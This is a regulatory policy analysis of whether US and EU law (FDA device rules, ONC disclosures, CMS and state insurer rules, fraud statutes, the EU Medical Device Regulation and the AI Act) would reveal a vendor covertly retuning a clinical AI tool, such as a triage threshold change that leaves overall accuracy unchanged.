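A PCCP gives hospitals more information than a letter to file, but how much it protects patients depends on its acceptance criteria. Suppose a plan lets the manufacturer adjust cutoffs as long as the tool rates as urgent at least 90% of patients who later need intensive care. The current version identifies 95% of them. If the manufacturer moves the cutoff and the rate falls to 91%, the update still complies with the plan, but the tool misses 40 more of every 1,000 such patients. The FDA could prevent this by requiring each version to perform at least as well as the last. Even then, the criterion would not cover patients who don't need intensive care but are harmed by a longer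 wait.

The notice may also omit an update's most important effect. In Cleveland, the vendor promoted better stent detection, and radiologists discovered the fall in calcium scores only by comparing the two versions themselves.

A manufacturer that skips a required submission risks a warning letter, a product seizure or a court order. But the FDA would decide whether a submission was required by examining how the change affects safety and effectiveness, not who profits from it. A forecast that the new cutoff will shorten waiting times might be in a sales presentation that an inspector has no reason to request.

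Public records show little about how often manufacturers use each route. Wu and colleagues found that very few AI devices had a reported retraining. Manufacturers may have rarely retrained their models, or they may have done so and kept the record in their own files. The finding dates from 2024, before the final guidance on PCCPs, so it is a poor guide to current practice. The number of devices has also grown since then, to about 1,450 by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

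### Why adverse event reports miss a profitable change

Once a device is on sale, the FDA relies heavily on reports of harm. A manufacturer must tell the FDA, usually within 30 days, when it learns that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. The FDA puts many of these reports in a public database.

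This system works best when a single event can clearly be traced to the device, such as a pump delivering ten times the right dose. The retuned triage tool would rarely produce such an event. An emergency department with 100 patients a day sees 36,500 a year. If the tool lowered the ratings of 4% of them, 1,460 patients would be affected. If one in 500 of those came to serious harm because of the delay, that would be about three cases a year. Staff would review each case separately and might reasonably blame a crowded waiting room, an unusual illness or the nurse who accepted the rating. They would see the pattern only if someone compared ratings from before and after the update.

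A triage tool whose objective has been covertly changed might not count as malfunctioning. FDA regulations define a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended, and the manufacturer writes both the specifications and the labeling. If the tool still sorts patients by urgency and stays within its specifications, the manufacturer can argue that it works.

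The American Hospital Association objects that the reporting form "simply has categories for malfunctions, injury or death", according to *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The association wants more detailed reporting that reflects AI risks such as bias, invented output and model drift. A category for unexplained changes in output would also help with covert changes, because a hospital could report a failed replay test before any patient was harmed.

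A better reporting form would do little to help detect a shift toward billing or data collection, because such a shift does not normally injure patients and the scribe or coding tool responsible is usually not a medical device.

### The FDA's unfinished guidance on monitoring

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life. It covers marketing submissions as well as the design, deployment and maintenance of devices, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). *AI as health care*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, highlights the guidance's emphasis on monitoring performance after release to identify problems such as drift.

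The guidance is still a draft. The FDA put it on the lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, and in April 2026 MedTech Dive reported that Michelle Tarver, the head of the agency's device center, planned to issue a final version. The FDA has since moved it to the top-priority list for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even in the final version, the recommendations will not be legally binding on manufacturers. Readers may need a new search term to find it, because the FDA now calls AI "super intelligence" in official documents (RAPS, *FDA to refer to AI as ‘super intelligence’ going forward*).

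In September 2025 the FDA also asked for comments on how to measure the real-world performance of AI devices, including how to detect drift in their inputs and outputs. Manufacturers urged it not to create a new system. AdvaMed, a trade association, argued that the FDA should use existing quality rules and avoid unnecessary burdens. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association pointed out that manufacturers already have to gather feedback, handle complaints, control faulty products and monitor devices after sale. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, said companies already study device logs and complaints.

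Their case is fairly strong for accidental faults. A manufacturer wants to know if its model has deteriorated, it has data from many hospitals, and a second set of rules might produce more paperwork than information. FDA inspectors also examine the existing systems. RAPS reports that the inspectors' most common findings under the recently revised quality rules include problems with risk management, outsourcing and purchasing, and complaint handling. These findings show that the FDA enforces the rules, but also that manufacturers' own controls often have gaps.

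The argument is weaker for a covert change of objective. The manufacturer chooses what to monitor, and a company that deliberately lowered urgency ratings would not treat the result as a fault. Its complaint system would help only if a hospital noticed the change and complained.

Congress has asked the FDA to report on whether it needs new legal powers to monitor AI devices after hospitals start using them. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on regulating generative AI and asked for comment on risk assessment, review before sale and monitoring afterwards. It received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The paper concerns medical devices, so any rules that follow may not apply to a scribe that only writes notes.

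### The federal disclosure rule that ends on December 28

Some software outside the FDA's authority has had to meet a separate disclosure rule. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, certifies medical records systems. Hospitals need certified systems to take part in some Medicare programs. Since January 2025, a certified system that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, which ONC calls source attributes.

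Several of these facts would help a hospital look for a changed objective. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the tool's developer, its funding source, its release and any revision dates, its intended use and the uses it is not meant for. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) adds the tool's known risks and how the developer validated it and would monitor it. If a drug company paid for an alert, an honest entry under "funding source" would name the company.

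ONC's final rule, HTI-5, abolishes the disclosure requirement. The rule appeared on October 28, 2026 and takes effect on December 28, according to GAO's report to Congress on it, *Department of Health and Human Services*. The requirement still applies until then. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, explains that the rule also ends developers' duties to manage the risks of predictive tools and to keep the disclosures up to date.

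ONC's proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes only 14 and revises seven, but ONC kept its proposal to end the AI disclosures entirely. It argued that clinicians rarely opened them during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also considers the safety of algorithms a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

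ONC is probably right that few doctors read 31 facts about a sepsis alert during a shift. Most commenters still opposed the change. Nonalgorithmic reports that some argued the real readers were the hospital staff who buy software and oversee its safety. These staff could use the disclosures to compare what a vendor had promised with what the tool later did.

The disclosures were a limited defense against covert changes because the vendor wrote them. A hospital could use a revision date to decide when to run a replay test, but the vendor could leave a new threshold or prompt out of the entry. The rule also applied only to tools supplied by the developer of a certified records system, and most hospitals with generative AI get at least some of it from another company. From December 28, a hospital that wants the same information will have to ask for it in its contract, which again favors large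 health systems.

The discrimination rule is a poor replacement. It requires hospitals to look for decision support tools that could discriminate by characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce that risk. A triage tool that gave older patients less urgent ratings might therefore attract attention, but one that moved the cutoff equally for everyone would not.

### Medicare's limits on coverage algorithms

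The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has come closer than the other agencies to forbidding a covert change of objective. Medicare Advantage insurers must follow Medicare's coverage criteria. Where those are incomplete, insurers can add their own, but only if they publish them. In a February 2024 memo, CMS told insurers that an algorithm may not apply unpublished criteria or change the published ones over time.

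The memo covers the criteria for approving care, but an insurer can change its results without changing those criteria. If EviCore turned up its dial, for example, reviewers would still apply the same published criteria, so the change would probably comply with the memo.

naviHealth's reported staff target is closer to a violation. CMS lets insurers use software to predict how long a patient will need care, but the prediction alone cannot justify ending coverage. If a medical director ended coverage on day 17 only because nH Predict had forecast 16.6 days, that would break the rule. In practice, the letter to the patient would cite the published criteria, and an auditor who read the file would find no mention of a target.

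CMS can audit insurers, fine them and stop them from enrolling new members. It can also compare denial rates, as the inspector general did in 2026 for naviHealth and other contractors. None of this routinely gives CMS a history of thresholds or staff targets. In late 2024 CMS proposed further safeguards for insurers' use of AI but left them out of the final rule in April 2025.

CMS has much better information when it is the buyer. In a pilot program called WISeR, six companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments under traditional Medicare. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained program records through a lawsuit. Nonalgorithmic reports that in the first three months CMS sent compliance demands to four of the six companies over late decisions, apparently inaccurate denials and a website that was not ready. CMS did not announce the demands.

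The records also show the AI's decisions before human review. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinical review raised the share to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). The companies earn part of their pay from the savings on denied care, so they have a motive to send more requests to review.

These two figures can help detect a moved threshold. If the AI's approvals fell from 62% to 50% the following quarter while the final share stayed near 84%, the AI would have become stricter and reviewers would have reversed the effect. If the final share fell too, more patients would be going without approval, and CMS could ask whether the requests or the software had changed. A private insurer's total denial rate combines both stages, so the published rates for EviCore could not settle the question.

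### State laws that open algorithms to inspection

Some states regulate insurers' algorithms directly. California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, applies to health plans and insurers that use AI or other software for utilization review, and to their contractors. Under the law, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. The software must use the patient's medical history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on data about groups of patients.

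The law also requires insurers to keep the software open to inspection by state regulators, review its performance periodically, and use patient data only for its stated purpose. The inspection clause goes further than CMS's memo because it gives regulators access to the algorithm. An inspector in California could ask EviCore for its thresholds on two dates and the reason for any difference.

Regulators can inspect these tools but are not obliged to. SB 1120 doesn't require insurers to report each new threshold, so an inspector who sees only the current setting could not tell that it had changed. Requiring a physician to make denials would not prevent threshold changes either, since EviCore already leaves denials to doctors. An inspection limited to the software would also miss a target set for staff.

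Texas passed a similar law in 2025. It forbids reviewers from using an automated system to issue denials and lets the state's insurance commissioner inspect their use of such systems at any time.

State laws also leave out many patients. Federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, the business in which naviHealth operates. It also overrides state regulation of health plans that large employers fund themselves, even if an insurer runs them. A state regulator might therefore be able to inspect an EviCore threshold when it is applied to one patient, but not when the same threshold is applied to another with the same illness and doctor.

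### Kickbacks and false claims

The federal laws against kickbacks and false claims apply to all software, whether or not it is a medical device. They are also the only rules discussed here under which investigators routinely ask what a company knew and intended.

The Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully pay someone, or accept payment, to encourage the use of care that a federal program covers. Practice Fusion's settlement rested partly on this law. The statute is much less useful if no outside company pays. For example, a vendor that retunes its scribe to impress the hospitals that buy it may be acting dishonestly without taking a kickback.

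The False Claims Act applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money or causes someone else to do so. The vendor of an AI scribe could therefore be liable even though the hospital sends the bill. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard and deliberate ignorance, so a hospital that avoided looking into a suspicious jump in billing would be at risk. The government can recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each claim.

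The diagnoses determine how much of a billing shift the law covers. In the hypothetical audit of an AI scribe's notes, the new version added 60 diagnoses per 100 visits.

| Added diagnoses per 100 visits | Number | Could they support a false claims case? |
|---|---|---|
| No support in the recording or chart | 10 | Yes, if they raised a federal payment and someone knew or ignored the signs |
| Only mentioned by the patient | 40 | Possibly, if billing rules required evidence of care |
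| Examined, tested, monitored or treated | 10 | No |

The middle row is the largest, and lawyers could argue about it for years. A true diagnosis can still break a billing rule, but prosecutors would have to show that the rule was clear and that the company knew the claim was false. The law also protects only federal money, so private insurers must rely on their contracts and state fraud laws.

Prosecutors can demand emails, sales forecasts and design documents, which are the best evidence of purpose, but they usually need a reason to start investigating. The False Claims Act encourages insiders to provide one by letting them sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers, generally between 15% and 30%. An engineer told to favor higher-paying diagnoses would have both the evidence and a reason to come forward. Reporting a change that makes a triage tool keep patients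 waiting brings no comparable reward, unless the change also led to false claims.

### Who could find each change

The main law on patient data, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), limits vendors to the uses that the law and their contracts with hospitals allow. The Department of Health and Human Services can fine violators. The FTC can act against deceptive privacy promises, as it did against 1Health. Both agencies depend heavily on complaints, breach reports and news coverage, and a vendor that reuses recordings on its own servers may cause none of these.

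The following table compares the three objectives. It separates hospitals from insurers for throughput, because different agencies oversee them.

| New objective | Who could detect it | Who could punish it | Where nobody is assigned to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput, in a hospital's triage tool | The hospital, or an FDA inspector who reads the manufacturer's files | The FDA, if the tool is a device and the change broke its rules | Lawful changes that favor speed, and tools that are not devices |
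| Throughput, in an insurer's review of care | CMS from denial rates and case files, or state inspectors where they have access | CMS for Medicare Advantage, and states for the plans they regulate | The history of thresholds and staff targets |
| Higher billing | The hospital from charts and recordings, insurers from claims, or an insider | The Department of Justice, if federal programs paid false claims | Which software version added a diagnosis, and true diagnoses that did not affect care |
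| More patient data | The hospital, if the data leaves its network, or an insider | The Department of Health and Human Services, the FTC and state attorneys general | New uses of data already on the vendor's servers |

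## What EU regulators can see and require

A company that sells clinical AI in the European Union may have to follow two product laws. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers software with a medical purpose and already applies. The AI Act of 2024 covers AI in every industry and sets its strictest requirements for systems classed as high-risk. Those requirements start in December 2027 at the earliest.

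### How the two laws treat each product

Under the device law, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, prediction or treatment. The law sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Manufacturers can certify most class I products themselves. For higher classes they must pay a notified body, a private organization that governments authorize to certify devices. Virtually no medical software is in class I, according to *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR*, an overview by the German law firm Gleiss Lutz.

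A product can be high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. It may be a device, or a safety component of one, that a notified body has to certify, or it may have a use that the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency patient triage.

| Product | Medical Device Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage model | A device, probably class IIb or III, because a wrong rating can cause serious harm | High-risk in both ways |
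| AI scribe that only writes notes | Probably not a device | Not high-risk |
| AI scribe that also recommends treatment | Probably a device, class IIa or higher | High-risk if a notified body has to certify it |
| Billing tool | Not a device | Not high-risk |

Like US device law, these laws therefore cover scribes and billing tools least. The AI Act requires many systems that generate text to mark it as AI-generated, and since December 2, 2026 this has applied even to systems already on sale before August 2026. But the mark does not show what the vendor tuned the system to do. An insurer's review algorithm like EviCore's would probably not be a device either, but it could be high-risk under the AI Act if a public authority used it to decide who is eligible for public healthcare.

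The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 and narrowed its definition of "safety component". AI used solely for purposes such as service efficiency or convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health. A vendor could add a patient-flow module to a certified device and describe it as an efficiency tool. If the module delayed care for very sick patients, the health exception should make the high-risk rules apply again, but someone would first have to show that the module endangered health. Emergency triage models remain high-risk because the Act lists them separately.

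### A threshold change that leaves accuracy the same

Suppose a vendor raises the score at which its triage model rates a patient urgent. The stated purpose is still to support emergency triage, and the vendor tells nobody.

| Per 1,000 patients | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Needed urgent care and rated urgent | 180 | 160 |
| Needed urgent care but not rated urgent | 20 | 40 |
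| Did not need it but rated urgent | 100 | 80 |
| Did not need it and not rated urgent | 700 | 720 |
| **Overall accuracy** | **88%** | **88%** |

The model now rates 40 fewer patients urgent, which eases pressure on a crowded department, but it misses twice as many of those who need urgent care. Overall accuracy is the same because the 20 extra misses cancel out the 20 false alarms avoided. Measures of how well the scores rank patients don't change either, because the scores are the same.

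### What the device law would reveal

**Surveillance plan.** The manufacturer must plan how it will collect and review evidence about a device once it is on sale, which is called post-market surveillance. The plan states which data the manufacturer will collect and which results would make it reconsider the balance of benefits and risks. Tracking missed urgent patients should reveal the new threshold, but tracking only overall accuracy would not.

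**Periodic safety reports** summarize what the surveillance has found. Manufacturers currently update them every year for class IIb and III devices and every two years for class IIa, as Gleiss Lutz explains. Even an honest report might therefore not reveal the extra misses until a year after the change.

**Trend reports.** The manufacturer must tell the national authority about a statistically significant rise in non-serious incidents if the rise could affect the balance of benefits and risks. It compares incidents with the rate it predicted in its own technical file. If the file predicted up to 50 missed patients per 1,000, the manufacturer would not have to report a rise from 20 to 40.

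**Incident reports.** The manufacturer normally has 15 days to report a serious incident to the national authority, or 10 if a patient has died or unexpectedly become seriously worse. This duty applies only once the manufacturer knows of the incident and sees a possible link to the device. As in the US, one patient's delayed care may not reveal that link. EU law requires governments to encourage hospitals to report suspected serious incidents, and some countries, including Germany, make hospital reporting mandatory.

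A manufacturer needs the notified body's approval for a change that could affect a certified device's safety or performance. Doubling the number of missed urgent patients should qualify. But the manufacturer first decides whether a change needs approval, and it could file the new threshold as a minor adjustment. The notified body audits the manufacturer at least once a year and might find the entry, but for class IIa and IIb devices it examines only a sample of technical files.

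| Document | Who receives it | Can the hospital see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance plan | The notified body, and authorities on request | Only if the manufacturer agrees |
| Periodic safety report | The notified body, and authorities on request | Only if the manufacturer agrees |
| Trend report | The national authority | Usually not |
| Serious incident report | The national authority | Usually only reports it made itself |
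| Request to approve a change | The notified body | Only if the manufacturer agrees |
| Safety notice about a corrective action | Hospitals that use the device | Yes |

The product's label may give the hospital a better clue. EU rules require a new device identifier when a software change alters the product's original performance, its safety or the interpretation of its data. The rules list new or modified algorithms among the examples of such changes. For minor revisions, such as bug fixes, the manufacturer has to change only the production identifier, which for software is usually the version number. A hospital that records both identifiers can run a replay test whenever either changes, although a vendor could move a threshold without changing either.

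The US and EU differ in who learns of a change and when. In the US, the FDA learns of an individual change before release only if the manufacturer makes a submission. Otherwise, it may learn of the change during an inspection. In the EU, the notified body should learn of a significant change before release and may find other changes at its yearly audit, but the national authority may never hear of a change that causes no reported incident. Neither system guarantees that the hospital will learn that a threshold has changed.

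### What the AI Act would add

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider, usually the vendor, did not plan for in the first assessment and that alters the system's intended purpose or affects its compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

The new threshold doesn't change the stated purpose, so the answer depends on whether it affects compliance. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and instructions that state it. If the instructions state only 88% overall accuracy, they are still true, but if they also state that the model identifies 90% of urgent patients, they are now false, because it identifies 80%. The vendor must also manage known risks, so a regulator could argue that doubling the rate of missed urgent patients affects compliance whatever the instructions state.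 As under the device law, however, the vendor is the first to decide whether the change affects compliance.

If a system continues to learn after sale, the vendor can also avoid a new assessment by setting out changes at the first one, because those changes do not then count as substantial modifications. As with the FDA's PCCPs, a plan with loose limits might cover the whole change of objective. But the instructions must describe the planned changes, so a hospital could spot loose limits before it bought the product.

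The Act requires the technical documentation to describe what the system is "designed to optimise for", which is the closest either law comes to making a vendor state its objective. A vendor that moved the threshold to relieve crowding would have to update this description or leave a misleading one on file, although a description as vague as "effective triage" might fit both versions. Authorities can demand the documentation and, under stricter conditions, the source code, but hospitals have no general right to either.

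**Automatic logs.** High-risk systems must automatically record events that help identify risks and substantial modifications. Suppose a model rates patients only by comparing a score with a threshold. If its log shows that it rated a patient with a score of 31 as urgent in February and another with the same score as not urgent in April, those two entries show that someone changed the threshold.

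The Act does not specify that a triage log must contain the score, the threshold or the version number. It requires vendors and hospitals to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws require longer. A hospital that becomes suspicious in November about a change in March might therefore find that the February entries have been deleted. The hospital may also have no access to logs on the vendor's servers, so the contract should give it copies.

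**The vendor's monitoring.** Vendors must collect and analyze data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life, to check that it still complies. A vendor that analyzes only overall accuracy would again find no change. The EU's omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027. If the template listed missed cases and false alarms separately, this kind of change would be much harder to overlook, but vendors could decline to use the template.

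**The hospital's duties.** A hospital must monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions and pass relevant findings to the vendor. If it has reason to think that normal use endangers patients, it must inform the vendor and the national authority and stop using the system. It must also report serious incidents immediately. A hospital could comply by monitoring only what the instructions mention and still miss the new threshold. If it ran a replay test, it would find the flipped cases and could take them to an authority that can demand the vendor's documents. But it might hesitate to report a danger if it then had to stop using its triage software.

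The hospital could become the system's legal provider, and take on the vendor's duties, if it moved the threshold beyond what the vendor had planned and the change counted as a substantial modification. The omnibus would then require the original vendor to supply technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and provide access for testing.

### What applies in December 2026

The device law's rules on surveillance and changes to devices are in force, but the European Union postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties in the omnibus because technical standards and national oversight bodies were not ready in time.

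| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | Most of the AI Act, but not the high-risk duties |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as emergency triage |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for AI devices that need a notified body |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A triage model that is also a certified device falls into both groups, so a cautious vendor would prepare for December 2027. The Act's article on monitoring by providers is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are also postponed.

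According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated in October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the rest.

Many products will remain exempt even after the new dates, because the high-risk duties will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. A vendor that changed a threshold in 2029 would therefore have a strong reason to call the change insignificant, since a significant change would make the old product subject to all the duties. The 2030 deadline limits this exemption for systems intended for public authorities. Many European hospitals are public, but whether they count as authorities may be disputed.

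The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), dated June 19, 2025, is official guidance on how the two laws fit together. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a consultancy's explanation of the guidance, says that most AI devices that need a notified body are high-risk, that the AI Act does not change their device class, and that a manufacturer can use one quality and surveillance system for both laws if it meets both sets of requirements. *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the guidance also addresses changes planned in advance. A combined system saves work, but any measure left out of it will be missing under both laws.

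### The proposed revision of the device law

On December 16, 2025, the European Commission published its *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* on medical devices. It argued that weaknesses in the existing rules harm patients by reducing the supply of devices and hindering innovation (European Commission, 2025). Gleiss Lutz describes the main changes.

| | Current rule | Commission's proposal |
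|---|---|---|
| AI Act's high-risk requirements | Will apply directly to certified AI devices | Would largely stop applying directly |
| Medical software | Usually class IIa or higher | Generally class I, with higher classes for riskier uses |
| Periodic safety reports, class IIb and III | Every year | Every two years |
| Periodic safety reports, class IIa | Every two years | When necessary |
| Serious incidents other than deaths, serious deterioration and public health threats | Report within 15 days | Report within 30 days |
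| Certificates | Valid for up to five years | No fixed expiry, with periodic reviews |

Reclassifying software could matter more for covert changes than the longer reporting intervals. Class I software usually has no notified body to approve a new threshold, and software without a notified body would not be high-risk as a device under the AI Act. Gleiss Lutz doubts that the change would move software into class I on a large scale, because the wording might still put much of it in class IIa. An emergency triage model would probably stay in a higher class because of the harm it could cause.

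The Commission also proposed moving medical devices from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act, which would exempt them from most of the Act. The Commission would then have to take the Act's requirements into account when adopting detailed rules under the device law. A triage model might still be covered because emergency triage is also a listed use, though vendors could dispute that.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, kept devices in Section A when they agreed on the omnibus in May 2026. As a compromise, the final text lets the Commission limit duties where the device law already provides equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these limits by August 2, 2027. They could affect logs, instructions and technical documentation, but not the hospital's duty to monitor or the provider's post-market monitoring.

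The revision of the device law could reopen the question. In *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026), written before the omnibus became law, the law firm Taylor Wessing expected the revision to be the main forum for settling the overlap. The Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament was due to vote in December (Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026)). It would then have to agree on a final text with the Council.

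### The dispute over having two laws

Manufacturers say the second law duplicates requirements in the first. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, from the industry association MedTech Europe, gives the example of AI that helps pathologists detect cancer. The device law already requires the software's maker to demonstrate clinical validity and monitor safety, and the association says a separate assessment would add no meaningful safety check. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* calls the revision of the device law "the critical vehicle" for concerns the omnibus left unresolved. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports that speakers at a conference in Barcelona also wanted a simpler framework.

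In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) objects to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems in general. She calls the omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" because they postponed those requirements without fixing them.

By contrast, Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warns that the move to Section B would leave AI devices with the "high-risk" label but without meaningful high-risk obligations. It also warns that copying the AI Act's requirements into the device law would not close the gap. The nonprofit wrote the paper in March, when members of the Parliament were considering the move.

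The manufacturers have a good point about surveillance and change approval. Reviews under both laws check whether a product is still safe and performs as promised, and a second reviewer who saw only the 88% figure would miss the new threshold just as the first did. But the device law has no clear equivalent of the AI Act's requirements for automatic logs, a record of what a system optimizes for, and monitoring by the hospital. The EU could add these requirements to the device law and keep a single assessment. The Commission's proposal does not do so directly, and a duty to take them into account later is a weaker guarantee. If devices moved to Section B before those detailed rules existed, a vendor could sell a high-risk device with no specific legal duty to keep the logs that would reveal a changed threshold.
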